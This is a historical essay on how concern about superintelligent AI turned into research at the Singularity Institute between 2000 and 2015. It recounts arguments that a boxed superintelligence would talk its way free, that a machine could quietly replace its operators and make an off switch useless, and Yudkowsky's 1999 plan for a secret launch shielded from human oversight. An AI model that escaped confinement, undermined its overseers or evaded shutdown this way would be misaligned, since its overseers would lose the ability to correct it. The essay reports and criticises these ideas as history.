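# How existential risk from AI became a research programme at the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2015

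## The worry about superintelligent machines before anyone was paid to study it

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit, founded in July 2000 to build an artificial intelligence that could improve itself. Within a few years its main thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had concluded that such a machine might destroy humanity unless somebody first worked out how to give it safe goals. By 30 January 2013, when the institute took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it was becoming a small mathematics group working on that problem.

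A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. An intelligence explosion is when machines design better machines and soon far exceed human ability. In the institute's early writings, "the Singularity" meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI" meant an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay benevolent as it improves itself.

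The worry is much older than the institute. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), compiled while he was the institute's executive director, starts with the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 called for war to the death against machines before they became the masters. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had developed gradually as they passed between many people over decades. Three texts still deserve a close reading. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the institute staff's concern to two of them, Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's 1993 essay. The third is earlier and concerns much less intelligent machines.

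### Wiener, Good and Vinge

Norbert Wiener was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course.

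Wiener's counter-example was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs scored each possible move with fixed weights for things like pieces gained and mobility. A learning program also reviewed its past games and changed the weights to fit the ones that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, he reported, such a program could beat the person who had written it. He acknowledged that the programs were clumsy in the endgame and that at chess they were only fair amateurs.

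Wiener worried about the speed of machines. People control a machine by watching what it does and reacting, but if it works much faster than they do, it may cause damage before they understand what it is doing. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the rules for scoring victory in a war game left out something the country cared about, a military machine trained on the game could lose the country while winning by those rules. Wiener wrote that where nobody can intervene in time, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

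None of this requires a machine more intelligent than its makers, and Wiener thought the brain would stay ahead at some level for a long time. The factory, the war game and the fairy tales he retold about literal-minded magic all concern something that does exactly what it is told. This complicates a common reading of him. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces today's talk of existential risk from AI back to cybernetics and takes Wiener to mean that capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it. One passage supports this reading, in which Wiener compared the machine to a clever slave and held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He had no method for checking a purpose in advance, and his closing advice was to use the imagination harder.

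Irving John Good was a British statistician, then at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He held that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

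Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than we do, but not that the process would run away, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good gave no argument on that point, but he did answer two other objections. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that nobody would bother to build a machine with human intelligence when there were cheaper ways of making people. Good replied that if a machine of ordinary intelligence were possible, then one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. He also addressed the science-fiction idea of a machine that refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job, answering that it could gradually improve itself instead.

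For Good, the happy ending depended on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard, because the instructions would come from the machine itself and would be useful only if it were already cooperative. Good did not pursue the point. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and most of it is about memory, meaning and how the brain works. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world, but admitted that the value might be negative and that the human race might become redundant. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

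Good's other writings came closer to the problem the institute later worked on. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already said that the outcome could be utopia or extermination and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprinted, he explained why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. People would therefore have to watch its "motivation", as they do with politicians. He proposed an association to consider the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. Muehlhauser's timeline, which runs to 1993, lists no such association. By 1982 Good was suggesting that people might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical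 problems that stood in the way of making it ethical, which again required the machine to be docile.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularised the term "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted that this would happen within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the prediction largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He saw four possible routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point.

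Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He then discussed two proposals for keeping such a machine safe, both from the work of Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology.

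One proposal was to lock the machine up and examine its answers before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner, with jailers who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the jailers' time. Over some years of its own time, he argued, the prisoner would come up with helpful advice that would also set it free. The other proposal was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would favour versions without them. For the same reason, he thought laws against the technology would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

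These arguments rest on analogy and incentives, and Vinge was open about how much could be wrong with them. He allowed that the Singularity might never happen. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had estimated that machines with the raw power of a brain were ten to forty years away, but a minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people supposed. If so, the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short. He named human extinction as one possible outcome, though not necessarily the most frightening. He had hoped to conclude that improving human minds was a clearly safer route, but found he could not. He still thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions, because they would start the process, though it might not be clear what the right nudge was.

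### Mailing lists, nanotechnology and a definition

People took up that question mainly outside universities. The Extropians mailing list started in 1991 and served people who wanted to use technology to extend human life and abilities. Muehlhauser credits it with hundreds of discussions in which members proposed ideas that Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed in public. His claim is hard to check for the list's earliest years, which the available archive doesn't cover. Muehlhauser wrote that subscribers had agreed to keep posts from before 1998 private, but conceded that he had probably got the year wrong after a commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that the archive included posts from 1996 and 1997.

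Fifteen selected posts from a mailing-list debate in September 1998 give a sense of such talk (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hal Finney began by suggesting that if posthumans stand as far above people as people stand above insects, nobody alive now can hope to work out how they would behave. The economist Robin Hanson replied several times. Vinge also joined in, as did Yudkowsky, who had turned nineteen the week before his posts.

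The Foresight Institute was the other meeting place. It was concerned with nanotechnology, the prospect of building things atom by atom, and with what might go wrong if someone released tiny machines that could copy themselves. As with superintelligent machines, a single accident or malicious person might do damage from which nobody recovered. Early in 2000 Yudkowsky posted a plan for bringing about the Singularity to the Extropians list, and that May he hurried out a new version of his AI design in time for a Foresight gathering.

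Bostrom (2002) supplied the missing category in *Existential Risks*, which sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A catastrophe can therefore count even if people survive it. A world war with conventional weapons would not count, because humanity could eventually recover.

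People learned to handle fires, epidemics and dangerous animals by living through them and adjusting, but nobody can learn that way from a disaster from which humanity cannot recover. Bostrom also made risk depend on what people know at the time. When physicists tested the first atomic bomb, some feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but by his definition it was an existential risk when they ran the test.

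Bostrom ranked the sudden extinction scenarios roughly by probability, offering the order as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and third the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine follows instructions literally, as Wiener had feared, and has the abilities Good had described. Bostrom was surprised by how little systematic work existed on any of these dangers.

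Academic and amateur work on existential risk grew out of the same mailing lists and gatherings. The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. Bostrom, then at Yale, first gave his paper at a special-interest meeting during a Foresight gathering, and in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* he wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. In a post titled *Existential Risks* on 12 May 2001, Bostrom (2001) told the Extropians list that he had a presentable version. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the finished paper in March 2002, 20 months after the institute opened, so the institute did not simply take up an idea from a university. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

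### The institute, and what would count as research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in September 1979, had been writing about the Singularity since he was seventeen and was twenty when the institute opened. He founded it with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). The dates below follow the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Founding, with the mission of creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI |
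| June 2001 | Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, first full version |
| March 2004 | Tyler Emerson becomes executive director |
| February 2005 | Move from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 2006 | First Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford University |
| May 2007 | New mission: "safe, stable, and self-modifying" general AI |
| February 2009 | Michael Vassar announces that he is president; Yudkowsky starts the community blog LessWrong |
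| November 2011 | Luke Muehlhauser becomes executive director |
| May 2012 | Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, publishes a long critique |
| November 2012 | First workshop on logic, probability and reflection |
| December 2012 | Singularity University announces that it has acquired the Summit |
| January 2013 | Change of name to Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
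| 2015 | Nate Soares succeeds Muehlhauser |

An organisation can have a mission, a conference and a blog without doing research, so a list like this does not settle when the worry became a research programme. Four tests help:

- Paid staff, meaning people whose job is to work on the question.
- A stated problem, narrow enough that somebody could tell whether a proposed answer works.
- Published results that go beyond restating the danger.
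- Outsiders who can check those results or build on them without first joining the group.

Wiener and Vinge held posts in mathematics and Good worked at a computer laboratory; none of them was paid to study superintelligence. They did better on the second test. Wiener's demand that the machine's purpose match the real one and Good's demand that the machine serve human beings both set problems to solve, but neither man said how anyone would recognise a solution. They published arguments and forecasts, which outsiders could dispute and did dispute at length on the mailing lists, but there was not yet a result for anyone to extend.

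## The first plan was to build a self-improving AI

On 1 January 2000, six months before the institute existed, Yudkowsky posted a plan for building a smarter-than-human machine in about ten years. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it, and that he intended to spend his life making the plan real. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, using the intelligence it gains from each redesign to make the next one.

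### A race against nanotechnology

Human extinction was already a major concern in this plan, but the threat was nanotechnology and AI was the remedy. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnological warfare would eventually become capable of destroying humanity. He saw little hope in a ban, because he believed that attempts to suppress a technology only do more damage. His alternative was to create, before the weapons were ready, a mind powerful enough to prevent the catastrophe. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote.

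He set the target at 2010 and preferred 2005. He based these dates on his guess at how long people had before more destructive technologies came into play, not on when a seed AI was most likely to arrive. He warned that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. He then fitted the work to the deadline, with four years to get an AI industry going and six for everything else, and described all his development times as wild guesses. Both dates passed without a seed AI or the weapons on which he had based the deadline.

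Yudkowsky did not expect a small team to work that fast. He believed that a mind needs an enormous amount of original design, more than any one project could pay for. He blamed earlier failures in AI on the hope that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware or knowledge would be enough. He therefore wanted outside programmers to share the work, as they had with the Linux operating system, whose code anyone may read and improve. To attract companies, he planned to make the first product an AI that helped people write and debug software. He noted that information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so there was plenty of money to save.

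He worked out the technical steps backwards from the seed AI. Most of them belonged either to Flare, a new programming language, or to Aicore, a framework for AI programs. The main ones were these:

| Stage | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Flare Zero | A partial version of the language, good enough to attract volunteers |
| Aicore One | A basic reasoning system, with knowledge that programmers write by hand |
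| Flare One and Two | The complete language, then a version with AI built into it |
| Aicore Two | A rewritten system, and a worldwide pool in which AIs exchange what they have learned |
| Self-optimizing compiler | An AI that can translate and speed up any program, including itself |
| Aicore Three | Modules that learn to work together without a programmer's help |
| Elisson | The seed AI |

Aicore's building block was the "domdule", or domain module, which would let the AI reason about one subject. Each domdule needed data structures to represent the subject and small routines to pick out simple facts, such as similarities and causes. It also needed links between those facts and the system's goals, and a way to design something that would achieve a goal. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer would write a module for cash-flow analysis, and the rest of the system would supply planning, prediction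 and any skill it had already learned, such as spotting anomalies. The most important module was the one for source code, because the AI would consist of source code.

Self-improvement would begin with that module. Once the AI could read machine code as easily as the original program, it could rewrite any software, including its own. Yudkowsky expected such a system to become superbly efficient and pick up some new tricks, but he thought it would need a creative spark to produce a wholly new design or do scientific research. For the stage at which the spark had to appear, he wrote, "We will add the spark of creativity". His only hint of a method was that a self-modifying mind that understood search should be able to find new designs among all the possible ones.

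Good had argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but he had not explained why improvements would not become harder to find. Yudkowsky tried to explain this by arguing that a mind that redesigns itself follows a different curve from the evolution that produced human intelligence, and that this curve has no particular reason to flatten at the human level. He added that humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, so programming ability should jump sharply at about the human level. The first argument is reasonable, but it does not rule out a plateau far below human ability, which is roughly where he expected the earlier stages to stall. The comparison with Neanderthals is weak evidence. Yudkowsky himself said that he was partly hoping and partly guessing.

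Yudkowsky described the final stage in much more detail. When a version of Elisson seemed able to complete its self-improvement, the institute would run it on its own machines or quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps a couple of million dollars. The AI would then develop advanced nanotechnology, ideally in a small laboratory in the institute's basement. He expected this to take days. Tiny machines would spread around the world in secret, and the public would find out only once there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots.

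As a precaution, later versions of Aicore would have goal systems designed for the possibility that one of them took off unexpectedly. But Yudkowsky gave more space to the danger of human interference. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the institute's directors lost their nerve just before the launch or demanded something like Asimov's laws. He wanted the person who knew most about the AI to decide how to program it, because he thought such a person was unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal. Staff contracts would allow the engineers to leave together and take the code. This protected the project from bad directors but left nobody able to stop the engineers if they were wrong. The arrangement looks even worse given Yudkowsky's later conclusion that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

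### The founding, and what the founders dropped

Yudkowsky had also estimated what an institute would cost. Legal work for an empty organisation would cost $1,000 to $12,000. Between $100,000 and $1 million would support one or two projects, and about $10 million would pay for full development teams. He thought that with $100 million to $1 billion or more, the institute should definitely reach the Singularity and might even beat the deadline. He based these figures on little more than the Foresight Institute's spending of $404,000 in 1997. He decided against venture capital because investors would probably insist on a proprietary design, and chose a public charity because foundations rarely give grants to anything else.

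Sources disagree about the day the institute began. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, gives 22 July 2000. According to the institute's web page, as quoted in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the three founders incorporated it under Georgia law on 27 July. The institute's first tax return confirms the month but not the day. 27 July is the safer date because the institute itself gave it for a specific legal act.

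Accounts of the institute's purpose also differ. Some say it was founded to accelerate AI, while its tax form for 2000 gives the purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The form is better evidence of what the institute told the government, but organisations normally complete a return after the year has ended, and by the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky was writing about Friendly AI. The wording may therefore reflect later thinking. Although "accelerate" isn't the official wording, it fairly describes the thinking that led to the institute, because the plan from before the founding is mostly about speed.

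The institute announced on 8 April 2001 that it had received tax-exempt status and could accept donations. Foundation grants had been a main reason for choosing this legal form, but the institute's web page listed individual donors as its only source of money.

By then Yudkowsky had declared large parts of the plan obsolete, in a note dated 1 September 2000 in the timeline. He wrote that the institute might not need an AI industry at all and did not currently intend to develop the AI as open source. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought, but he kept the old strategy as a fallback. This reversed his argument from the start of the year that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He based the new view on a revised design document,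 *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and had no working program to support it.

### The design on paper

The document had been growing for two years. Yudkowsky (1998) announced a first version on a mailing list on 7 September 1998. It was about half finished and had several joking titles, one of which included the phrase "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". The finished sections covered domain modules, the AI's model of the world, how one improvement might set off others, and "grounding", the question of how symbols inside a program come to mean anything.

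Version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* followed on 18 May 2000. Yudkowsky (2000) told the list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" and that this was only the beginning. He was more restrained in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice for the Foresight Institute's readers. There he described a paper on how to build a general intelligence and on the special problems of an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code, and said he expected to extend it considerably.

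Yudkowsky (2002) gave the fullest version of the theory two years later in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for a book on general AI that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. The chapter divides a mind into five levels. The lowest is code. The second is the sensory modalities, such as vision, and an AI might have an additional one for source code. The third is concepts, which are general ideas that a mind draws from sensory experience. The fourth is thoughts, which combine concepts, and the fifth is deliberation, which links thoughts to solve a problem or make a plan.

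Yudkowsky's main claim was that intelligence has no single essence. He compared it to a body, in which the heart does a specialised job but the body stops working without it. He thought AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything, and so had tried logic, neural networks and other ideas one at a time, dropping each when it failed to produce a mind. He pointed to Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. In 1999 he had called it the best existing example of a seed AI. Now he complained that hardly anyone had reused its methods, though he conceded its results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated.

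He also argued that a designed mind could start out simpler than an evolved one. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so each part of an organism has to be useful before the next one can build on it. If an eye needed five independent genes, each present in 20 per cent of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have all five, and none of the genes would do much good without the others. Our ancestors therefore evolved a great deal of complicated machinery before general intelligence appeared. A human designer can add several parts at once, so Yudkowsky proposed to begin with crude versions of all the necessary parts. Together they might form a "complete but imbecilic mind", and even its limited intelligence would help to build more.

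This is a clearer starting point for self-improvement than the creative spark of 1999, but it depends on knowing which parts are necessary. Yudkowsky stressed that complexity for its own sake was worse than useless and that a mind needed the right parts doing the right things. This makes the theory hard to test, because if somebody built all five levels and the result was not intelligent, the fault could lie in the theory or in any one of the parts. He acknowledged a similar weakness in his case for including the senses. Researchers had failed to build intelligence without them, but they had also failed to build intelligence that did not walk on two legs, so failure alone did not show that the senses were necessary. He relied instead on specific hypotheses about what the senses contribute to thought, but the chapter offered no working program or experiment to support them.

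The institute now met the first of the four tests for a research programme, because Yudkowsky worked there as a research fellow. It had also published a theory that outsiders could read and dispute. But the only clear sign of success would have been a finished seed AI, with no smaller results along the way that outsiders could check.

### Flare

Flare was the only part of the original plan that the institute tried to build with a team. In April 2001 a list member, Adrian Tymes, objected that the plan credited Flare with solving problems although nobody had seen its specifications. Brian Atkins (2001), replying as a director of the institute, said that only documents on the institute's own site were certain to be up to date. Tymes had also offered to help write part of the software, but Yudkowsky (2001) answered that work could not begin without at least one full-time person to run the project.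 Yudkowsky was too busy to do this himself because he was working on Friendly AI, the subject of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

On 24 July, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Fwd: flare announcement* that the institute's board had chosen the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin to lead the Flare project. KurzweilAI reported the news the same day in *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001). The project's website listed a team of five, with Myshkin as manager, Yudkowsky responsible for specifications and architecture, and three other programmers.

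According to the Singularity Institute (2001), Flare would have been the first "annotative" programming language. It would have stored both programs and data in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information. Anyone can add labels to XML without breaking what is already there, so a programmer or an AI could add notes about what part of a program does or how it relates to other parts, and other software could read and use them.

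The Flare project had lost much of its original purpose. Flare was not strictly necessary for the first AI in the 1999 plan, but Yudkowsky wanted to start with it because it was easier to build and explain, and would give the institute users and an early success on the way to an AI industry. By 2001 the institute no longer expected to need that industry. The Singularity Institute (2001) now argued for Flare on the grounds that existing tools were inadequate and that Flare would let an AI examine and change its own source code. It also said that an AI's thought processes did not depend on the programming language, and that the first prototype would probably have to use Python. The team was still working on Flare's specification and hoped to write the first line of code in late August.

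No usable version of Flare came out, and the sources give two dates for the project's end. It was still active in December 2001, when the institute secured the flare.org domain name. According to the Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky*, the institute quietly shelved it less than a year after the launch, which means by July 2002. The timeline dates the official cancellation to 2003, based on a page from a wiki for one of the mailing lists. Most likely, work stopped in 2002 and the institute confirmed the cancellation the following year.

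The Wikipedia article also gives a reason for the decision. The institute had concluded that inventing a new language to tackle AI "just reflected an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". This explanation is second-hand and was written in hindsight, but it fits what the institute did next. It went back to theory and started no other language.

### Looking for programmers

In an update to supporters in April 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. He was planning a book on rationality that might attract them. On 1 June 2004 the institute published *Becoming a Seed AI Programmer*, a job description for a future development team. It also announced the British software engineer Michael Wilson as an associate researcher, the second person after Yudkowsky to have an official research role.

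The document set such a high standard that some capable people later said it had discouraged them from getting in touch. A fundraising drive from July to October 2004 raised only $35,000, far less than the minimum of about $100,000 the plan had set for one or two projects. Tyler Emerson, the executive director, was only the second full-time employee.

In 2005 the institute still had no finished design for a larger team to program and no date for starting full-scale work, though it tentatively planned to use the programming languages C++ or Java. Yudkowsky had turned to the question of what goals the AI should have, and had published a proposal on it in May 2004. The hiring effort did not lead to a coding project, and in 2007 the institute changed its mission from creating a self-improving AI to developing a safe and stable one.

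### OpenCog

The institute supported one more attempt to build a general AI, an open-source project called OpenCog. Goertzel, who had co-edited the book that included Yudkowsky's chapter, became the institute's research director and led the project. It began in 2008 with code from his company, Novamente. OpenCog stored its knowledge in a large network of weighted links, and several different programs worked on that network together. One drew uncertain conclusions from this knowledge, and another evolved small programs to solve problems.

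OpenCog resembled the 1999 plan in some ways. Volunteers could contribute, and Goertzel shared Yudkowsky's view that intelligence needs many cooperating parts, but they disagreed about what those parts should be. Yudkowsky had called semantic networks, which represent knowledge as labelled links between ideas, "poisonous to AI research", and OpenCog's central store was at least related to them. OpenCog also had running software, unlike any of Yudkowsky's designs.

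The arrangement ended in 2010, and Goertzel continued OpenCog elsewhere. They most likely split because he and the institute no longer wanted the same thing. Goertzel thought the way to learn about general AI, including its dangers, was to build early versions and study them. People at the institute had come to believe that building general AI without a theory of safe goals could be fatal, a view Goertzel rejected in an essay that October. By the end of 2010, which Yudkowsky had once set as the deadline for a seed AI, the institute was no longer trying to build one.

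## How the institute came to see AI itself as the danger

Under the 1999 plan, a superintelligent machine would save people from nanotechnological weapons. Yudkowsky worried little about the machine's own goals, because he believed a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it. By about 2003, he had come to believe that a superintelligence would pursue whatever goal its design gave it, and that most such goals would lead to human extinction.

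### Morality as something to find out

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, a 2008 post in a series about his earlier mistakes, Yudkowsky traced the first belief to his youth. He had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking hard, and it seemed obvious to him that morality required intelligence, since nobody could explain even a simple puzzle about cooperation to a chimpanzee. When people told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being good, he thought they were in denial. He concluded that a superintelligence would be supremely moral.

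Yudkowsky (1998) made a more careful argument in *Singularity Analysis*. He asked readers to imagine an AI with some goals that it had good reasons for and others that were arbitrary. As the AI repeatedly rewrote its own mind, the arbitrary goals would drop out, because nothing held them in place, and they would not come back. He gave an 85 per cent chance that beyond some level of intelligence the rational goals were certain to win, at least in an AI that people could design. He thought it only "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence would keep goals that humans had programmed into it, and he warned people not to try programming them in.

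He did not assume that the machine would be kind. In the same essay he asked whether superintelligences would need atoms for anything and whether they would value people. If they needed atoms and did not value people, everybody would die. He said he had seen excellent arguments on both sides and had no idea which were right. In December 1998 he told a member of the Extropians list that the Singularity was a tidal wave that "does not turn to our wishes" (Yudkowsky, 1998).

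Yudkowsky knew before the institute existed that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but he did not yet believe that it might be wrong to do so. In January 1999 he described morality as a reality independent of any observer, and said he wanted to build superintelligences because he had no idea what morality required. When a list member complained that every definition of objective morality was circular, Yudkowsky suggested that objective morality might be the set of choices a superintelligence makes. He expected superintelligences to all make the same choices, or at least to all rule out certain ones. This definition makes his view almost impossible to refute, because whatever superintelligences agreed on would count as right.

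He also had an argument that building such a machine must be right, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth the same, and it makes no difference whether anyone builds the machine. The expected gain from building it is therefore:

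p × (gain if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

The possibility that life has no meaning adds nothing to the expected value of any action, however likely that possibility is, so people should act as though life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so people needed a superintelligence to tell them what it was.

The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows that people can ignore the case in which nothing matters. It does not show that, if something does matter, a superintelligence would discover it or act on it. In 2008 Yudkowsky attributed his mistake to assuming that whatever is "right" must also compel any mind to act. He warned that he was reconstructing the argument from memory and found his old writing too painful to read. He remembered the step about meaninglessness correctly, since the 1998 essay also gives a moderate probability to life being meaningless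 and says that this possibility cancels out when one decides where to put one's effort.

Bostrom objected at the time. On 4 December 1998 he told Yudkowsky that his argument rested on a false premise, that nobody knows what the objective morality is. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted two days later, Bostrom also doubted that being superintelligent implied being moral, since some very intelligent people are very wicked. He thought people should build a moral system into the machine. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer" and asked why a machine that could recognise good and bad would need anyone to give it values. Bostrom (1998) maintained that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good" and how they intend the word to apply, but that people should still build the values in. His position, which he put to Yudkowsky 19 months before the institute opened, implies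 that knowing what is good is different from wanting to do it. That distinction later became central to the institute's own argument.

Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for continuing. In March 1999 he gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of survival. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI, and he expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. To someone who believed these estimates, an AI with unknown goals could look like a reasonable gamble.

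### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's first doubt concerned a donor. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled wondering in 2000 whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, probably would. Anyone who felt that way had a reason to support a rival project, and Yudkowsky hated the thought of people fighting over the first superintelligence. He therefore began to look for a fallback morality that the AI could use if no objective one existed. This meant working out how to give an AI a goal, a problem he had previously left to the AI, though he thought he was only fixing a small flaw.

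By September 2000, Yudkowsky had formed only part of his later argument. On 5 September, he warned that nobody could assume an AI would share behaviour that evolution had given its makers. In the same discussion, he wrote that an AI would have a friendly goal because "the programming team put it there." On 6 September, he added that programmers could set the ends of a very intelligent AI but not the means it would choose. He later kept all three points. But late on the evening of 6 September, he also wrote that if there was an objective morality, the AI would discard the programmers' suggestions anyway. He believed his goal system could handle both possibilities, whether or not such a morality existed.

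On 6 November, Yudkowsky told the list that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. He said he had got over this and could now describe the whole problem in terms of cause and effect. He later dated his decisive realisation to two years after this message. He probably changed his mind in two stages. In 2000 he stopped relying on objective morality to make an AI safe, but he took longer to accept that his own earlier design would certainly have killed everyone.

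Yudkowsky recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that in 2001 he still treated Friendly AI as a precaution. He thought that if you did not know whether one design would be friendly, you should choose another that you knew would be. He was not sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips, and he still wanted the institute to start programming as soon as it had the money.

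The last step came from an unfinished science-fiction story with a device that made a chosen event certain to happen, along with whatever had to happen first. The device neither thought nor evolved, yet it steered the world towards a particular outcome, as human intelligence and natural selection also do. Yudkowsky compared the three and arrived at the general idea of an "optimization process", which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

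An AI takes in information through its senses and uses a model to predict the outcome o(a) of each action a it could take. A utility function U scores every outcome, and the AI takes the action for which U(o(a)) is highest. If somebody replaces U with a different function, the model predicts just as well as before, but the AI steers towards something else. Greater intelligence improves the predictions and the search for actions, but it does not make U more humane.

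Yudkowsky then looked back at the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. Such tools make sense for a machine that has yet to learn the meaning of life, because they would be useful whatever the answer turned out to be.

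The date of this realisation is uncertain. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, which Yudkowsky posted on 30 September 2008, puts it in late 2002. Five days earlier he had written that he was unsure of the order of events, let alone the year, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. One reader remembered most of it happening about a year earlier, while the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the final step to 2003. A commenter quoted back to him a post of 9 December 2002, but it doesn't settle the date. He said in it that he would welcome research on enhancing human intelligence if someone provided at least $100 million a year, but that humanity was not paying enough attention and computers kept getting faster.

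Yudkowsky had certainly reached the new view by May 2004. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), his next proposal for an AI's goals, remarked that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than AI. On his website, he calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. This favours late 2002 as the date of the change, although it is not independent evidence.

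Some people who defended the institute still held something like the old view. In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticised its guidelines for safe AI. A defender replied that the guidelines were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered, as he records in *SIAI critique*, that values can only come from other values. On that point he was closer to Yudkowsky's new position than the institute's defender was.

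*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* also describes Yudkowsky's decision that he had to admit he did not know how to build a safe AI and was not ready to write code, although this would lower his status among AI researchers. He also rejected the argument that a careful project must hurry because a careless one might finish first, since even the best project available would save nobody if it was not good enough. He still intended to build an AI, and about eighteen months later the institute was advertising for programmers.

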